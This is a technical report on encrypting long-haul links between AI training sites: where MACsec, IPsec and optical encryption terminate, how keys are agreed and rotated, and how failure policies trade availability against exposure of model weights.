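Variation in delay, or jitter, can hold up training because an exchange finishes only when its last packet arrives. Clock synchronization tests give some idea of how much delay varies with MACsec. Devices that use the Precision Time Protocol (PTP) calculate the difference between their clocks by assuming that messages take equally long in both directions. If encryption delays one direction more than the other, the clocks will be off by half the difference in delay.

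EANTC, an independent test laboratory, has run such tests on routers from several manufacturers. Its *PTP over MACsec* reports constant clock errors of about 80, 16 and 11 nanoseconds on three routers. Even if MACsec caused the whole 80-nanosecond error, the delays in the two directions would differ by only 160 nanoseconds. In the 2026 round, EANTC tested three pairs of Cisco and HPE devices, and all stayed well within the telecom industry's limits. Variation this small matters to mobile networks but not to a gradient exchange that takes 1.6 seconds.

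### Equipment and power

A 10-terabit link needs thirteen 800-gigabit ports at each end. If the routers or transponders already include encryption, the operator may pay for a license or a more expensive model but needs no extra devices. Otherwise, it has to replace them or add separate encryptors. Support can also depend on how a port is set up. Extreme Networks, for instance, lists 40-gigabit ports that support MACsec only when split into four 10-gigabit ports.

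The RoCE BALBOA project reported that its 100-gigabit AES block used 5 percent of the programmable chip's logic, compared with 3.4 percent for the entire RDMA engine. Eight AES blocks, enough for 800 gigabits per second, would use about 40 percent. A purpose-built chip can fit the same function into much less space, which is one reason to build encryption into the port's own chip.

Vendors describe how much power encryption uses only in general terms. Rambus calls MACsec's extra power per port "modest" but gives no figure in watts. Electronic Design says optical encryption needs less processing than encryption at layers 2 and 3, because it requires little buffering and no complex packet filtering.

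Encrypting a 10-terabit link in software would draw roughly 54 kilowatts at each end, since it would take 350 of the processors used in the RoCE BALBOA test, each rated at 155 watts. The computing equipment at Microsoft's Wisconsin site draws almost 7,000 times as much. The servers and the processor time taken from other work would be a larger expense than the electricity. In the BlueField-3 experiment, encrypting in software used 81 percent of a 64-core server's processing capacity, and moving the encryption to the card reduced this to 45 percent.

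## Where does the encryption end, and who can read the traffic beyond that point?

Encryption protects traffic only up to the point where it is decrypted. Anyone who controls a device beyond that point can read the gradients and weights. An operator can reduce the number of people with this access by decrypting closer to the accelerators, but then switches along the way can't add up gradients and monitoring tools can't inspect the traffic.

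### Termination points from the fiber inward

| Termination point | Where traffic is readable | Staff with possible access | What an attacker has to compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transponder | The transponder, its cable to the router and everything further in | Optical, network and server staff | Any of these devices or cables |
| Coherent pluggable module | The module, the router and everything further in | Network and server staff | The module, the router, or an internal switch, cable or server |
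| Switch or router port | The router and everything further in | Network and server staff | The router, or an internal switch, cable or server |
| Inline network encryptor | The encryptor, the cable on its inner side and everything further in | The encryptor's administrators, network and server staff | The encryptor or anything on its inner side |
| Network card | The card, the server's memory and the accelerator | Server staff | A card or a server |
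| Accelerator | The accelerator's chip and memory | Anyone who can change the software it runs | The accelerator or the training software |

A transponder that encrypts still exchanges unencrypted traffic with the router. Ciena's product page for its WaveLogic 6 Extreme encryption module describes a unit with eight ports on the router side and up to 3.2 terabits per second of encrypted capacity. A full chassis handles 12.8 terabits per second, so it holds four units and has 32 unencrypted ports. The cables from these ports may be a meter long, or they may cross a campus if the operator keeps the transponders where the fiber enters and the routers in another building. An attacker who can reach one of these cables can read its traffic without breaking any cipher. In *1.6T quantum-safe encryption*, Gomez lists not needing external devices as an advantage of encrypting in the transponder, but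 this doesn't protect the cable between the transponder and the router.

A coherent pluggable module eliminates the need for that cable because it sits in the router's port. Unencrypted data crosses only the electrical contacts between the module and the router, and an attacker would have to open the router to tap them.

Traffic is readable inside the router whether the module or the router's chip decrypts it. Routers for long links have large buffers, which can hold more than a gigabyte of readable gradients during a burst. An attacker who takes over the router's software may not need special tools, because many routers have a built-in function that copies traffic from one port to another for troubleshooting.

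An inline network encryptor lets a company give one team control of the encryption and another team the router. If the encryptor sits between the router and the fiber, a network engineer can't turn off encryption by changing the router's settings, but the router still handles readable traffic. An encryptor for IP packets can instead go on the data center side of the router, which then forwards only ciphertext.

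When the network card encrypts traffic, none of the network equipment between the servers can read it. According to Google Cloud, encrypting traffic between authenticated endpoints removes the need to trust the lower layers of the network. The data is still readable in the server's memory, in the accelerator and on the connection between them.

Network-card encryption also creates many more termination points. Encrypting a 10-terabit link at the routers takes 26 ports, while a large training run may have 100,000 network cards. Taking over one card exposes only that card's connections, unless many cards share a key, as in Ultra Ethernet. But an attacker who controls the machines at an endpoint may not need the network traffic, because a single rack can hold a whole model in memory. Microsoft reports that a rack at its Fairwater sites gives its GPUs over 14 terabytes of pooled memory, enough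 for seven copies of a 2-terabyte model.

If the accelerator did the encryption, the network card and the server's main processor would handle only ciphertext. Each accelerator would need a cipher circuit as fast as its network connection, which runs at 800 gigabits per second at Fairwater. The accelerator would still have to decrypt the gradients before doing ordinary arithmetic on them. In the statements below, no operator describes this arrangement for links between sites.

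### Should MACsec be in the switch chip, on the board or in the module?

Chipmakers disagree about which chip in a router should contain the MACsec circuits. Marvell, which makes the signal-processing chips inside coherent modules, wants to move the circuits into those chips. It says long-distance networks have typically put MACsec in the switch chip, where space is scarce and expensive and some upgrades require taking the whole system offline.

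A separate MACsec chip could sit beside the switch chip on the circuit board. Marvell objects that this design would probably also need a retimer (a chip that restores fast electrical signals) and that upgrades could still take the system offline. A module with MACsec is no larger than one without it, and technicians can replace the module without opening the router.

Marvell (2026) announced two such modules in March, with the first samples due in the second half of the year. The COLORZ 1600 runs at 1.6 terabits per second over up to 1,000 kilometers. The new COLORZ 800 covers the same distance at 800 gigabits per second, or 2,000 kilometers at 600. Atlanta and Wisconsin are about 1,100 kilometers apart, just beyond the 800-gigabit range. At 600 gigabits per second, a 10-terabit link would need 17 modules at each end instead of 13. The operator could also add a regenerator, but if it built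 one from these modules, it would have to leave MACsec off there to keep the traffic from being readable in a roadside hut. Converge Digest's *Marvell expands 1.6T optical DSP portfolio* lists another Marvell chip with MACsec, the Aquila M, for shorter distances.

Broadcom put MACsec in its Jericho4 router chip, which went on sale in August 2025. Hertz (2025) interviewed two Broadcom managers for *Broadcom Reveals Ethernet Fabric Router IC for Distributed AI Computing* and reported that every port can encrypt at line rate with no loss of throughput. The chip may well encrypt that fast, but MACsec's tags still use a little of a full link's capacity. Converge Digest reports that Jericho4 can drive long electrical connections without external retimers, so Marvell's objection about retimers applies to a separate MACsec chip on the board, not to Jericho4.

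Cisco also builds encryption into the main chip. Its 8223 router has a single P200 chip that handles 51.2 terabits per second and supports both MACsec and IPsec. Cisco says the router uses about 65 percent less power than a 2023 router of similar capacity that needed 92 chips. Most of that saving presumably comes from combining the chips that forward traffic, not from where the encryption happens. IPsec is a practical advantage over Marvell's modules if the route passes through routers that should not have access to the unencrypted data.

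Marvell's cost argument is strongest for an operator whose routers lack MACsec, because that operator can add encryption by changing the modules. An operator buying Jericho4 or the 8223 pays for the MACsec circuits anyway. Marvell also says that modules can cut the cost of long-distance networks by up to 75 percent, but this figure compares modules with traditional optical systems, so it doesn't measure the saving from moving MACsec.

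A 51.2-terabit router has the capacity of 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second, so replacing one module interrupts 1.6 percent of that capacity, while replacing the router's chip interrupts all of it. Cisco advertises its P200 chip as programmable enough to support future protocols, but cipher circuits are usually fixed in hardware, so changing the cipher may require a new chip.

Making the module compatible with other equipment is difficult. If it adds MACsec's tags, the router has to leave room for them, as it would for a separate encryptor. Marvell says it is working with makers of switches, routers and modules to make their products compatible, but OIF's work on this has only just begun.

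The choice among the three designs makes little difference to secrecy. The router handles readable traffic in all of them, and the designs differ only in whether that traffic also crosses a few centimeters of circuit board inside the router. An operator worried about a compromised router has to encrypt the data before it reaches the router.

### What the large operators say they encrypt

Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes its encryption layers in the most detail. It automatically encrypts all traffic that leaves its secured buildings for another region (a group of data centers in one area), using optical encryption or MACsec, according to its *Implementing encryption in transit across connectivity patterns with VPC Encryption Controls*. AWS adds a second layer of AES-256 encryption to traffic between customers' virtual networks in different regions before the data leaves the building, so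 an attacker who broke the outer layer on the fiber would still find only ciphertext.

AWS also has an encrypting network card, called Nitro, in many of its servers. The card works below the operating system, so customers don't have to change their software. The machines at both ends need a card that supports encryption. AWS sells a tool that blocks unencrypted connections, but it works only within a single region. A customer who connects to another region has to exempt that connection, and so depends on AWS's general statement for the long-haul part.

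Microsoft encrypts traffic between data centers with MACsec by default. According to Microsoft's *Encryption overview*, MACsec runs from point to point across the network hardware, so traffic is readable inside every device that ends a MACsec link. Customers can add encryption between their virtual machines. Microsoft's *Virtual network encryption overview* says this added encryption uses DTLS, a relative of the protocol that secures websites, and also works between regions.

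Microsoft's *Double encryption* gives three reasons for using two independent layers of encryption: someone may configure one wrongly, its software or hardware may have a flaw, or an attacker may obtain its key. If both layers end in the same router, the traffic is still readable there. A second layer between servers also protects against a compromised router.

Google encrypts closer to the data, using PSP within and between data centers. According to Google Cloud, ALTS, its system for authenticating internal services, uses PSP wherever suitable network cards are available. Google treats the interconnects between accelerators inside its AI supercomputers (ICI for its own TPU chips and NVLink for GPUs) separately. A gradient that arrives from another site may cross these interconnects after the network card has decrypted it. In its document, last updated in April 2025, Google does not promise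 to encrypt traffic on them.

Oracle's *The OCI backbone* says that MACsec secures all communications crossing the company's backbone between data centers. Meta's *10x backbone* (2025) describes the Express Backbone, a separate network for traffic between data centers. This separation keeps the traffic away from Meta's connections to outside carriers, but it doesn't show whether Meta encrypts the traffic.

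A company that rents accelerators from several clouds also needs to check where encryption ends between them. Google Cloud's *MACsec for Cloud Interconnect overview* states that MACsec on a private connection into Google ends at Google's edge router and does not encrypt traffic inside Google's network. Google recommends adding IPsec or TLS. According to Microsoft's *Define network encryption requirements*, one common type of private connection into Azure is unencrypted unless the customer adds encryption. AWS's connections to other clouds are safer by default because they carry customer traffic only while a MACsec session is active. Even so, model weights copied from one cloud to another are readable in the routers at the boundary unless the company encrypts them first.

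### Do these promises cover AI training networks?

Most of these statements are about ordinary cloud services, and their wording leaves it unclear whether they cover networks built for training. Microsoft, for example, promises MACsec for "Azure customer traffic" and then, in the same paragraph, for "all Azure traffic". Microsoft says its AI WAN, which connects the Fairwater sites, supports OpenAI, Microsoft's own Superintelligence Team and its Copilot products. OpenAI's training traffic might count as customer traffic, but the Superintelligence Team's would probably be covered only by the broader wording.

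Microsoft probably encrypts the AI WAN, since it already uses MACsec by default between data centers and the new network connects to the rest of Azure. But Microsoft doesn't mention encryption in its descriptions of the AI WAN, and the network is a new design with modified protocols, so engineers could have made different choices.

The AWS promise is the easiest to apply to training, because it covers all traffic between regions on AWS's global network. Oracle's promise applies to a fiber running directly between two training sites only if that fiber counts as part of the backbone. Google's main promise covers customer data, which may not include the weights of its own Gemini models. Its statement about PSP is broader, but the coverage depends on the network cards in use.

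To settle the question, an operator would have to name the devices that encrypt and decrypt traffic between its training sites and say whether the link keeps carrying data when encryption fails.

### Switches cannot add up encrypted gradients

Summing gradients inside switches is called in-network aggregation. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (Sapio, Canini and colleagues, 2019) describes SwitchML, which does this on a programmable Ethernet switch. The switch can only do simple arithmetic on whole numbers, so each machine multiplies its gradient values by an agreed factor and rounds them. With a factor of 100, the values 1.56 and 4.23 become 156 and 423. The switch adds them and returns 579 to every machine, and each machine divides by 100 to get 5.79.

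This reduces traffic. If the gradient has size U and n machines take part, the usual exchange, in which the machines form a ring, requires each machine to send and receive this much in total:

4U × (n − 1) ÷ n

With SwitchML the total is 2U, whereas it would otherwise be 3.75U for 16 machines. In tests on 16 machines, training was 1.13 to 2.27 times as fast with SwitchML as with NVIDIA's standard communication library over RDMA.

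If the network cards encrypt the gradients with AES-GCM, each machine combines its numbers with a different keystream before they reach the switch. The sum the switch computes is therefore meaningless, and the integrity tags no longer match. Sapio and colleagues suggest that an operator could leave training traffic unencrypted. That may be acceptable inside a guarded building, but not on a fiber that crosses other people's land. They also consider letting the switch decrypt and re-encrypt the data, which they expect to require substantial resources. This would also give the switch the keys and make it another point where the encryption ends.

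Their remaining idea is to compute on encrypted numbers. In the Paillier cryptosystem, multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum:

E(x) · E(y) = E(x + y)

With a 2,048-bit key, each ciphertext is 4,096 bits long, 128 times the size of one 32-bit number. Packing several dozen numbers into each ciphertext reduces this to a little over twice the numbers' combined size. The switch would still have to multiply 4,096-bit numbers at line rate, which is far beyond what SwitchML's hardware can do.

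A method that takes less computation works because the switch only has to add. Each machine adds a secret random number, or mask, to its value. If the values are 156 and 423 and the masks are 1,000 and 2,000, the switch receives 1,156 and 2,423 and returns 3,579. Machines that have the total of the masks, 3,000, subtract it to get 579. In practice, the machines would generate new masks from shared keys for every value, and the arithmetic would wrap around at 2³² so that the masked numbers look random.

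Neither method detects tampering. Both let the switch add to a gradient without knowing its value, so anyone who can change a packet can do the same. MACsec on each link would stop an attacker on the fiber, but not one who controls the switch.

This conflict arises mostly inside each site. If two sites each sum their own gradients before exchanging the totals, then n = 2 and the ring formula also gives 2U, so a summing switch between the sites would not reduce traffic. The operator can therefore let switches inside each building sum readable gradients and encrypt the totals at the edge with MACsec, IPsec or optical encryption. It could also have network cards encrypt only the traffic going to the other site. Either way, the gradients are readable in the building's switches.

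A central switch reduces traffic when there are many sites. With the 23 sites in Epoch AI's hypothetical run, it would nearly halve the 3.83U that each site would send and receive in a ring. But an attacker who took over the switch could read every site's gradients.

### What monitoring tools lose

Encryption in network cards also hides traffic from the company's own security staff. This is a problem for AWS customers who send traffic through a central firewall, because a virtual network that contains AWS's own firewall service cannot run in the mode that blocks unencrypted traffic. AWS recommends leaving that network in a mode that only reports problems and enforcing encryption in the networks around it. Traffic then arrives encrypted but continues to the firewall unencrypted. A customer who wants enforcement everywhere can run another company's firewall on servers with Nitro cards, but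 the card decrypts traffic before inspection, so an attacker could still read it at the firewall.

A security team might want to detect someone copying the weights over a training link. If the routers encrypt the traffic, a monitoring tool inside the data center can examine the packets before they reach the routers. If the network cards encrypt it, the tool can read only addresses, packet sizes and timing. That may be enough to detect a transfer to an unknown destination, but a theft disguised as normal traffic to the other site would be much harder to spot, because a legitimate gradient exchange can be as large as the whole model.

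Encryption in the network card can also make troubleshooting harder by hiding the packet numbers in RDMA headers from switches. These numbers show which part of a transfer went missing. Switches can still count dropped packets and measure delays. Techzine's *Cisco scales up Silicon One offering with P200 for scale across workloads* mentions a P200 function that measures latency between endpoints in hardware, which does not require reading the gradients being sent.

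Another response is to move the monitoring into the network card, where the data is readable anyway. *AI networking adds security* (Albertson, 2026) describes NVIDIA's BlueField-4, a card with built-in security engines. According to NVIDIA's Gilad Shainer, these engines work separately from the server's main system and collect data from its memory and storage. NVIDIA mainly wants to contain AI agents, not protect links between sites, but the card would also be a good place to look for stolen weights. But an attacker who took over the card could read its traffic and falsify the reports meant to reveal the theft.

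## How do operators keep keys matched and replace them without stopping traffic?

Two ports can exchange encrypted traffic only while both hold the same session key. Software in the routers or transponders normally sets up and replaces that key automatically. The operator still has to give each end a longer-lived secret or a certificate, which is a large task with thousands of ports.

### How two MACsec ports agree on a key

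MACsec uses a protocol called MKA (MACsec Key Agreement), which IEEE (2020) specifies in its 802.1X standard. The operator starts by giving both ports the same long-term key and a name for it, up to 32 bytes long. The ports send the name openly so that each knows which key the other is using. They keep the key itself secret and compute two further keys from it:

Message key = KDF(long-term key, "IEEE8021 ICK", key name)

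Wrapping key = KDF(long-term key, "IEEE8021 KEK", key name)

Each port uses the message key to compute an integrity tag for every key agreement message it sends, and the tag proves that the sender holds the long-term key. The port uses the wrapping key to encrypt session keys before sending them to the other port.

Each port also picks a random 96-bit identifier when it starts, and numbers its messages from 1. Suppose that routers in Atlanta and Wisconsin have just powered up:

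1. Atlanta sends its identifier, message number and priority.
2. Wisconsin checks the tag and replies with its own details, plus Atlanta's identifier and latest message number. An attacker replaying an old recording could not include these.
3. The ports choose a key server, which will generate the session keys. The port with the lower priority number wins, and the lower channel identifier breaks a tie. Here, Atlanta wins.
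4. Atlanta generates a session key, encrypts it with the wrapping key and sends it in a message that repeats Wisconsin's identifier and latest number.
5. Wisconsin checks those details, decrypts the session key and installs it.

IEEE recommends computing the session key from the long-term key, a fresh random number, both ports' identifiers and a serial number. The three messages in the key exchange take a total of about 17 milliseconds to cross 1,100 kilometers of fiber, plus processing time. If one port is still starting up and misses the first message, the exchange waits for the next one.

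From then on, each port sends a hello message every two seconds. A port that gets no current reply for six to eight seconds removes the other port from its list of live partners. The hello messages carry integrity tags but no encryption. Seaman (2025) explains in *MKA optimization for group CAs* that this was deliberate, so that a network administrator can diagnose problems without the long-term key. An eavesdropper can also read the messages and see when keys change.

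### Changing keys without losing a frame

At 800 gigabits per second, about 550 megabytes are inside 1,100 kilometers of fiber at any moment in each direction. If both ports discarded the old key at the same instant, the receiver could not decrypt any of that data. The two-bit association number in each frame prevents this. If the current key has number 0, the change works like this:

1. The key server sends a new session key with the number 1 and prepares to receive frames under either key.
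2. The other port installs the new key and reports that it is ready. Both ports are still sending under key 0.
3. The key server starts sending under key 1 and announces the switch.
4. The other port sees the announcement and starts sending under key 1 too.
5. Each port keeps the old key for three more seconds to decrypt late frames, then deletes it.

The key numbers run 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, so the receiver cannot mistake a late frame for one encrypted under a newer key. Nokia's *MACsec terminology* describes a router that holds two keys per channel in this way. The key server waits at most six seconds for the other port to report that it is ready. If that port still lacks the new key by then, it drops the frames that follow.

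A router can also keep encrypting while its control software restarts. MKA allows the two ends to suspend key agreement for up to 120 seconds and continue using the current session key. They cannot replace the key during that time, so that key needs enough unused packet numbers to last until the software is running again.

### How soon packet numbers run out

A MACsec port must stop sending before it repeats a packet number under the same key. IEEE sets the point for replacing the key at three quarters of the available numbers. An 800-gigabit port running at full speed would reach these limits:

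| Packet number | Frame size | Replacement due after | Numbers run out after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 64 bytes | 2.7 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| 32-bit | 4,200 bytes | 2.3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 64-bit | 64 bytes | 370 years | 490 years |
| 64-bit | 4,200 bytes | 18,000 years | 25,000 years |

MKA cannot reliably change keys as often as the first row requires. The ports delete the old key three seconds after each change, and MKA doesn't start another change until they have, which leaves 0.6 seconds to finish the next one. The key server also gets the other port's packet count from hello messages, which normally arrive only every two seconds.

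Three minutes is enough time for an automatic key change, but a 120-second software restart could take up most of it. MKA also limits how often the key server may issue new keys while other devices are joining. Seaman (2017) noted that these limits still apply when packet numbers are about to run out, and that traffic will inevitably be interrupted if the limits persist.

Josh C (2018) reported on a mailing list that a MACsec link much slower than those between AI data centers stopped after about 4 billion packets, or 5 terabytes. An 800-gigabit port sends that much data in 50 seconds. Another participant explained that the packet numbers had probably run out and recommended a program that replaces keys automatically.

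Automatic replacement can fail too. In *MACsec interface eventually stops receiving packets when hardware offload is enabled*, a user reported in February 2026 that a link stopped after 3,221,225,471 packets, one short of the three-quarter mark. Restarting the key agreement program let the link carry the same number of packets again. The user suspected that key replacement did not work with the network card's encryption hardware, since it seemed to work in software. A short test would miss such a fault, so an operator should run each new port past at least one key change before putting a training job on it.

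Juniper's *MACSec* requires the 64-bit version on every interface of 40 gigabits per second or more. With 64-bit numbers, the counter no longer forces a key change in practice, so the operator has to choose how often to change keys. Google Cloud specifies every eight hours for private connections into its network. Cisco (2025) lets operators of its 8000 series routers choose an interval from one minute to 30 days, but the timer is off by default, so a stable link left on that setting could use one session key for years.

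The interval between key changes determines how much an attacker could decrypt with one stolen session key. An 800-gigabit port sends 2.9 petabytes in eight hours, or more than 1,400 copies of a 2-terabyte model. Changing the key every minute would reduce that to 6 terabytes, or three copies.

### How IKEv2 differs

IPsec gateways use IKEv2, which the internet standard RFC 7296 (2014) defines. The two gateways first create a shared secret with a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In its classic form, Atlanta picks a secret number *a* and sends gᵃ, and Wisconsin picks *b* and sends gᵇ. The calculation uses modular arithmetic with very large numbers, so an eavesdropper cannot feasibly recover *a* or *b* with an ordinary computer. Both gateways can compute the same secret:

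(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ

The gateways then use a second exchange, which is encrypted, to prove their identities with certificates or a pre-shared key and set up the first IPsec keys. The two exchanges take two round trips, or about 22 milliseconds over 1,100 kilometers.

Either gateway can replace a session key by requesting a new security association. The two ends set it up, move traffic to it and delete the old one. Each packet's SPI identifies its key, so packets using the old and new keys can overlap, much as they do with MACsec's association number. IKEv2 has no elected key server, and each gateway enforces its own limit on key age. If both start a replacement at once, they compare random numbers from the exchanges and delete the duplicate association.

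IKEv2 does not require regular hello messages either. A gateway that has received nothing for a while can send an empty request, and it drops the connection if repeated requests get no answer. The timing varies by product, so an operator who wants failures detected within seconds has to configure and test it.

Unlike MKA, IKEv2 provides forward secrecy, which helps protect recorded traffic if someone later steals a pre-shared key. In MKA, an attacker who recorded the link could use the stolen key to compute the wrapping key, decrypt the recorded session keys and read the traffic. In IKEv2, the gateways use the pre-shared key only to prove their identities, so the attacker would still need *a* or *b*, which the gateways should have deleted.

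Changing MACsec session keys does not provide forward secrecy when the pre-shared key stays fixed. Hauser and colleagues say that MACsec's key exchange provides forward secrecy, but Seaman does not claim that changing session keys provides it. An operator can get forward secrecy by creating each long-term key through a suitable certificate exchange. Separately, quantum computers could break the usual Diffie-Hellman methods.

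### Key exchange between transponders

Transponder makers use their own key exchange methods, because the FlexOsec standard defines a channel for the messages but not their contents. Ciena says an older product line uses separate sets of keys for authentication and data, as well as elliptic-curve cryptography, which includes a compact form of Diffie-Hellman. Ciena advertises key changes "down to the second", and its newer 1.6-terabit product also changes keys every second.

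At 1.6 terabits per second, 1,100 kilometers of fiber holds about 1.1 gigabytes in each direction. A transponder also needs to keep the old key briefly after a change to decrypt the data still in transit. FlexOsec frames carry a key index that identifies which key to use. A round trip takes 11 milliseconds, which leaves time for a complete exchange every second. MKA cannot change keys this quickly because it keeps each old key for three seconds.

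Changing keys often helps most when the keys are independent. If a transponder computed each new key from the previous one alone, an attacker who stole one key could calculate all the later ones. A buyer should therefore ask how often the transponders perform a new key exchange, as well as how often they change the session key.

### Pre-shared keys or certificates?

A 10-terabit link needs 13 long-term keys, one for each pair of 800-gigabit ports, and an administrator could enter them by hand. Epoch AI's hypothetical run would need 7,500 keys between each two neighboring sites, one for each pair of ports. With 23 sites in a line, an operator who changed the keys daily would have to distribute 165,000 new ones every day.

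Using separate keys limits the damage if an attacker steals one from a router, whereas stealing a single key used everywhere would let the attacker target every link. But separate keys take more work to manage and are easier to mix up. IEEE warns that if an operator accidentally gives different keys the same name, the failure can look like an attack.

With certificates, each router has its own private key, and a certificate authority signs a statement of the router's identity. Cisco's routers use a method called EAP-TLS:

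1. One router asks to join the link, and the other forwards its messages to an authentication server.
2. The joining router and the server check each other's certificates and create a shared secret.
3. The server passes the secret to the forwarding router over a protected connection.
4. Both routers derive the long-term MACsec key and its name from this login, and MKA continues as usual.

No administrator has to choose or copy the long-term key. Repeating the login also creates a new long-term key, and Seaman (2016) points out that in many networks this replaces the session key before its packet numbers run out. However, the routers now depend on a certificate authority, an authentication server and accurate clocks.

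Cisco's sample configuration shows how a careless setup can weaken this method. It generates a 600-bit RSA key, although the router suggests 2,048 bits. Researchers had factored RSA keys longer than 600 bits by 2005, and an attacker who factored a router's key could impersonate that router. The sample also makes checks for revoked certificates optional.

Automation helps with either method. Hauser and colleagues built a prototype in which a central controller works with a local controller on each switch to detect links, set up MACsec and replace keys. They tested it on software switches, so the results do not show how the design would perform across thousands of fast ports. IP Infusion's *MACsec* advertises automatic installation of the first key and counters that can warn an operator before a key runs out.

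### Scheduled keys and clocks

An operator using pre-shared keys can load a list of future keys, each with a start and end time. Cisco suggests this for daily changes and tells operators to let consecutive keys overlap by at least one minute. Both routers then change keys without contacting a central system, but their clocks have to match.

Suppose the old key expires at 00:01 and the new one starts at 00:00. If Wisconsin's clock is 90 seconds slow, Atlanta deletes the old key 30 seconds before Wisconsin activates the new one. The time without a shared key is:

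gap = clock difference − overlap

A one-hour overlap would cover almost any ordinary clock error, but it would not help a router that restarts with the wrong date and can reach its time server only through the encrypted link. Such a router needs a local time source or a separate management network.

Even when both clocks are right, traffic stops if the operator forgets to add new keys before the last one expires, because Cisco's router then ends the MACsec session. If the operator loaded the same key schedule on every port, the whole connection between the sites fails at once. Cisco recommends using keys that never expire or a fallback key, which takes over if the main key expires or no longer matches.

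A fallback key that never expires has to be kept secret indefinitely. Key agreement messages show the key's name, so an attacker with equipment in the fiber could block only the messages for the main key and force the routers to use the fallback. This would help an attacker who had already stolen the fallback key. The operator should therefore protect the fallback as carefully as the main key and replace it occasionally, but not at the same time as the main key.

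### Key storage and rotation in ExpressRoute

Microsoft's ExpressRoute Direct lets customers connect their own routers to ports on Microsoft's network. According to Microsoft's documentation, MACsec is off by default, and customers who use it manage their own keys. The customer supplies a pre-shared key, stores it in Azure Key Vault (Microsoft's service for storing keys and passwords) and decides when to change it. The customer can put the vault behind a firewall that still lets ExpressRoute retrieve the key.

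To change the key, the customer has to update its own router and Microsoft's separately. The connection is down from the first update until the keys match again. Microsoft recommends scheduling a maintenance window, moving traffic to a second link and updating one link at a time. A training run's exchanges will be slower during the change unless the second link has enough spare capacity.

The interruption comes from how the service handles keys, not from MACsec itself. Google Cloud's equivalent can hold up to five keys and switch between them without interrupting traffic. An operator that controls both ends of a link can avoid an outage by installing the new key at each end and confirming that it works before deleting the old one.

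A central store often keeps its most important keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses a key internally without releasing it. This works well for a certificate authority, which only needs the device to sign certificates. It gives less protection to a pre-shared MACsec key because both routers need a copy. Seaman suggests that a router could also keep its long-term key inside a protected component, but considers this very unlikely for session keys, which the encryption circuits must use directly.

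### Replacing and revoking a device

When a router fails, technicians have to give its replacement a key or certificate before the link can resume. With a pre-shared key, they can load the old key into the new router, but anyone who extracts that key from the discarded router could then attack the link. Changing the key at both ends and erasing the old router is safer. If the encryption is in a pluggable module, the operator also has to know whether the module keeps its keys when it loses power.

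With certificates, the replacement router gets its own certificate, and the operator revokes the old one. The other router needs no new key, but the authentication server has to check for revoked certificates, which it does only during a login. Cisco's sample configuration repeats the login every hour, so a stolen router could stay connected for up to an hour after the operator revokes its certificate. To cut off a compromised router immediately, the operator has to disable the port at the other end.

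In both cases, MKA creates a new session key automatically. The replacement router starts with a new random identifier, and the key server has to issue a new session key whenever a new identifier joins.

### When a site loses contact with its controller

A fiber cut or software fault can leave one site unable to reach the central key system while the training link still works. Routers with a list of scheduled keys keep running until the list runs out, so 30 daily keys give the operator up to a month to fix the problem. But if the key system updated only one site before losing contact, the two sites' keys no longer match, and the link may stop at the next key change.

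Links that use certificate logins can fail sooner. Kumar (2022) writes that an Arista switch blocks all traffic on a port by default when it cannot reach the authentication server to complete a login. With hourly logins, a server outage could therefore take down a healthy link within an hour. If the server is at the other site and reachable only through the encrypted link, the link cannot recover after a power failure, because the switch must reach the server before the link can carry traffic. Placing a server at each site avoids this problem.

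### How restarts can cause nonce reuse

A port loses its record of used packet numbers when it restarts, so it could repeat nonces if it kept the same session key. MKA prevents this by requiring the port to generate a new random identifier and wait for a new session key.

The identifier also blocks an attack described by Seaman, in which an attacker records the messages that deliver a session key from the key server, waits for the port to restart and replays them. A port with a new identifier rejects the recorded messages because they contain its previous one. Otherwise, it could accept the old key and start counting from 1 again.

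This protection depends on good random numbers immediately after startup, when some devices have few unpredictable events to draw on. If a faulty device could generate only 65,536 different identifiers, it would have an even chance of repeating one after about 300 restarts. With 96 truly random bits, a repeat is practically impossible.

Manually configured session keys lack this protection. A startup script that loads the same key and sets the packet number to 1 repeats nonces after every restart. The link appears to work normally, so the operator may never notice.

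### Stop the traffic or send it unencrypted?

If key agreement fails, a router can block the link or send traffic without encryption. Cisco's default policy, "must-secure", drops all ordinary traffic until the ports have a session key, while "should-secure" allows unencrypted traffic until then. Cisco's sample policy uses should-secure, so an operator who copies it replaces the safer default.

IEEE's standard has two similar settings, one for links where the login fails and one for links where MKA succeeds without turning on MACsec. An operator who wants no unencrypted traffic has to set both to "Never".

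Blocking traffic often causes little delay if only one port fails. On a link with 13 ports, the other 12 can take over, and an exchange that normally takes 1.6 seconds takes about 1.7. If every port fails, a tightly synchronized run has to wait. With 100,000 accelerators, a ten-minute outage wastes almost 17,000 accelerator-hours. If the training software times out and ends the job, the operator also loses the work done since the last checkpoint.

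Methods such as DiLoCo make such failures less disruptive. If the sites exchange updates every 100 steps and each step takes ten seconds, they have almost 17 minutes between exchanges, so a five-minute failure within that period does not delay training.

Sending traffic unencrypted keeps the job running but can expose the model within seconds. A 10-terabit link carries 2 terabytes in 1.6 seconds, and a single 800-gigabit port takes 20 seconds. If the traffic includes a full copy of the weights, an attacker could capture it before operators fix the keys a minute later. An attacker could also alter the gradients unnoticed.

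An attacker with equipment in the fiber can also cause this failure on purpose by blocking key agreement messages, letting everything else through and waiting for a should-secure port to start sending readable data. The policy therefore protects against passive eavesdroppers only while nothing goes wrong, and gives little protection against an attacker who can interfere with the link.

On ExpressRoute Direct, Microsoft chose to let the connection fail when the keys do not match rather than send traffic unencrypted. The same policy makes sense for a link that carries valuable model weights, along with spare links, a fallback key and regular checkpoints to limit the disruption from an outage.

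## Will recorded traffic stay secret against quantum computers and new attacks on cryptography?

The secrecy of recorded traffic depends on AES-256, which encrypts the data, and on the method that gave both ends the AES key. No known attack comes close to breaking AES-256. Key exchanges based on RSA or elliptic curves would fail against a large quantum computer. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

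### Recording now and decrypting later

Security agencies call this attack "harvest now, decrypt later". A briefing by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) cites NIST's warning that attackers may be counting on a future quantum computer. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*.

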